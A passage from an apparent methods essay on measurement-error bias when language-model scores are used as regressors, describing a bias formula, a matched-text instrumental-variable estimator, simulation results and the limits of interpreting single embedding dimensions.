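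Battaglia and co-authors (2025) assume a known statistical model for the measurement. In one of their cases, which *When Predictions Become Regressors* summarises, the true variable $x_i$ is a share and the researcher estimates it from $C_i$ items, such as the share of a month's articles that mention a topic. The estimated share has noise variance $x_i(1-x_i)/C_i$, and the bias of the OLS slope is approximately

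$$-\beta\; E\!\left[\frac{1}{C_i}\right]\frac{E[x_i(1-x_i)]}{\mathrm{var}(x_i)}$$

With 200 articles a month, an average $x_i(1-x_i)$ of 0.2 and a variance of $x_i$ of 0.01, the slope is about 10% too small. Battaglia and co-authors also propose an estimator that removes this bias. It is statistically efficient if the assumed model is right, but it requires heavy computation, and the error distribution of a language model's scores is rarely known.

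*When Predictions Become Regressors* replaces that assumption with an instrument built from the same data. The researcher splits the texts at random into two halves and matches each text in one half to its most similar text in the other. The match's score, $\hat x_{\text{match}}$, serves as the instrument:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{IV}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat x_{\text{match}},\, y)}{\mathrm{cov}(\hat x_{\text{match}},\, \hat x)} \;\to\; \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{cov}(x_{\text{match}}, x)}{\mathrm{cov}(x_{\text{match}}, x)} = \beta$$

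The noise drops out of the denominator because the two texts' errors are assumed to be unrelated. A poor match makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

In simulations with a true coefficient of −2 and low noise, the typical error of OLS was about 0.17 with either 5,000 or 50,000 texts. The typical error of the instrumental variable estimate fell from 0.25 to 0.09 over the same range, so it was less accurate than OLS in the smallest sample and more accurate in the larger ones. When all texts shared the same error, the instrument hardly helped. With 20,000 texts, its typical error was 0.92, compared with 1.01 for OLS. At a higher noise level, the typical errors were 1.43 with the instrument and 1.50 with OLS.

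A single language model often makes the same error on similar texts. If it overrates the slant of every article about taxes, a tax article and its closest match have the same error. The method assumes that errors average zero given the text, so it corrects only random variation, such as differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. A frozen embedding model gives the same text the same vector every time, so there is no such variation to correct.

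The method increased the estimates in two published studies. In a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, the estimated effect of gendered language on other members' reactions grew by 50–100% for most outcomes. In a study of Chinese firms, the estimated effect of political risk on poverty-relief spending also grew. Attenuation would explain both increases, but neither study has true scores to check the corrected estimates against.

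### No attribution to single dimensions

None of these methods yields a valid coefficient for an embedding dimension. DML fits separate prediction models for each fold. These may be boosted trees, which have no coefficients, or ridge regressions, whose coefficients are biased. The bias formula shows that small prediction errors have little effect on the estimate of $\theta$, but it doesn't limit the errors in the models' weights.

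A researcher can test one embedding dimension while using all the others as controls. With OLS, this gives the same coefficient as the ordinary probe, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, so the problems with the choice of axes, collinearity and multiple testing remain. Choosing a single direction on one set of texts and testing it on another is more promising, but the result still shows only an association, not whether the network uses that direction.
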